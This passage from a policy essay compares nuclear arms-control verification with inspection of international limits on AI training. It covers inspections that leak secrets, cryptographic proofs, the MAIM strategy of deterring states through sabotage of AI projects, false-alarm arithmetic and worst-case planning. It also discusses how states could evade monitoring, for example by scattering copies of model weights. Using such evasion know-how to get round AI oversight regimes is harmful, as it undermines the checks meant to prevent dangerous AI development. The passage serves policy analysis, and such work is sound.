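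Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that detection will keep up. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that tools for evading nuclear inspectors improve steadily because companies develop them for other purposes, while tools for detection improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to broader inspection rights, and the exposure of the Khan network led to better analysis of trade and shipping data. If governments wait for a similar crisis before they prepare to inspect AI, they may not be able to reverse it.

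### Inspections that leak

An inspector who can see enough to check a training run may also learn how to copy it. Nuclear inspections raised the same problem with centrifuges, the kind of machine that Khan had stolen. In the early 1980s, six countries, including URENCO's three owners, agreed on how to inspect centrifuge plants. According to an account that Cochran quotes, inspectors needed some access to the cascade halls, with an element of surprise, so that an operator couldn't make weapons material between scheduled visits without risking being caught. But the procedures also had to address operators' worries that inspectors would learn how the centrifuges worked.

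AI inspections could reveal more. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors might want to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them, and what it is running on them. Daley points out that this information could expose valuable training methods and show which sites do military work. As analysis improves, a rival can learn more from the same data, including data it saved years earlier. A state that fears this will disclose less, which leaves other states with more doubt, so they demand more access.

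Poorly designed inspections might therefore increase onward spread. If inspectors raised the detection probability from 90% to 95% but also caused leaks that raised k from 1 to 3, the miss rate would halve but the harm from each undetected success would double, leaving the expected harm unchanged.

Cryptography may help. Lawfare describes techniques that let a country run an agreed program on its secret data and prove to another country that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from a laboratory's secrets when a determined state is trying to extract them. He suggests that governments, laboratories and chip makers start testing such systems together before they negotiate a treaty. Seismologists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban.

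### Sabotage as a deterrent

A 2025 strategy for superintelligence would deter states from trying to dominate others through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. This is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that made such an attempt could expect covert cyberattacks at first and, if those failed, perhaps attacks on its data centres. The strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

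MAIM needs no treaty or inspectors, and its threat addresses the timing problem because sabotage during training would deny the violator its gain. But the threat works against a covert project only if rivals have enough intelligence to know the project exists, find it, and understand how close it is to success. Sabotage would also come too late if the state had already copied the weights to another site.

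The June 2025 strikes on Iran were a partial test of what force can do, and afterward inspectors lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium. A state with a hidden model could scatter copies much more easily than it could scatter uranium, and an attack would give it a reason to scatter them.

False alarms would also do more damage, because a government relying on sabotage might attack a site where inspectors could ask questions. Suppose a monitoring system checks 1,000 lawful data centres and one violator. It has a 90% chance of detecting the violator and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each lawful site, which is the rate the IAEA gives as an example for nuclear accounting. It would raise about ten false alarms and at most one true one. A state that attacked every suspicious site would mostly hit innocent ones. To avoid this, it would have to gather more evidence before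 each attack, and by then the model might be finished.

### The argument over worst cases

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification should free governments from planning for the worst case. They distinguish the IAEA's work of confirming that a country's nuclear energy programmes are peaceful from arms control, in which states check one another's compliance with negotiated limits. An agreement between the United States and China on AI training would be closer to arms control. In Panda and McKeon's experience, political problems have obstructed nuclear verification more than technical ones.

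In the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban, for example, Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Opponents of a ban had also exploited a real technical problem, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. They treated the assumptions most favourable to this trick as proof that nobody could enforce a ban.

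A month before Panda and McKeon published their essay, Daley made an argument that counts against it. Arms control between nuclear powers rested partly on each side accepting its vulnerability to the other. If a lead in AI could give one state a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring, and a single missed violation could decide the contest. In the deterrence calculation, G would be so large that only near-certain detection would deter violations. The states would then be negotiating mainly about the worst case.

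The harm calculation takes such fears into account without letting them determine the detection requirement on their own, because it uses the average number of further successes rather than the highest number anyone can imagine. Suppose a secret model has a 90% chance of staying with its owner and a 10% chance of spreading to nine others. A government that planned for the worst would demand a detection probability of 99%, but the average is 0.9 further successes, for which about 95% is enough.

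A rare disaster can still dominate the average. If there were a 1% chance that someone would publish the model and 900 groups would use it to do equal harm, the average would be nine and the required detection probability 99% again. This result depends heavily on the 1%, and nobody has good evidence for that figure. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly argues that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. It recalls that Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it could not. No similar calculation is available for how a disloyal engineer or a careless government will behave.

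The IAEA based the inspection standards it wrote between 1988 and 1995 on the worst-case assumption that any state might already have everything it needed to turn diverted material into a bomb. It later relaxed that assumption, and since the early 2000s it has increasingly designed inspections around each state's actual nuclear industry and the routes by which that state could get bomb material. An AI inspectorate could likewise concentrate on the few states with enough chips and skilled people for a forbidden training run. It would have to look more widely for stolen weights, because far more states could use them.

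Insisting on near-certainty could also leave governments with less detection than inspections would have provided. If inspectors can detect 90% of violations but the parties refuse to sign for less than 99%, they may have to rely on their own intelligence services. If those services caught only half of all violations, five times as many would go undetected as with the inspections.
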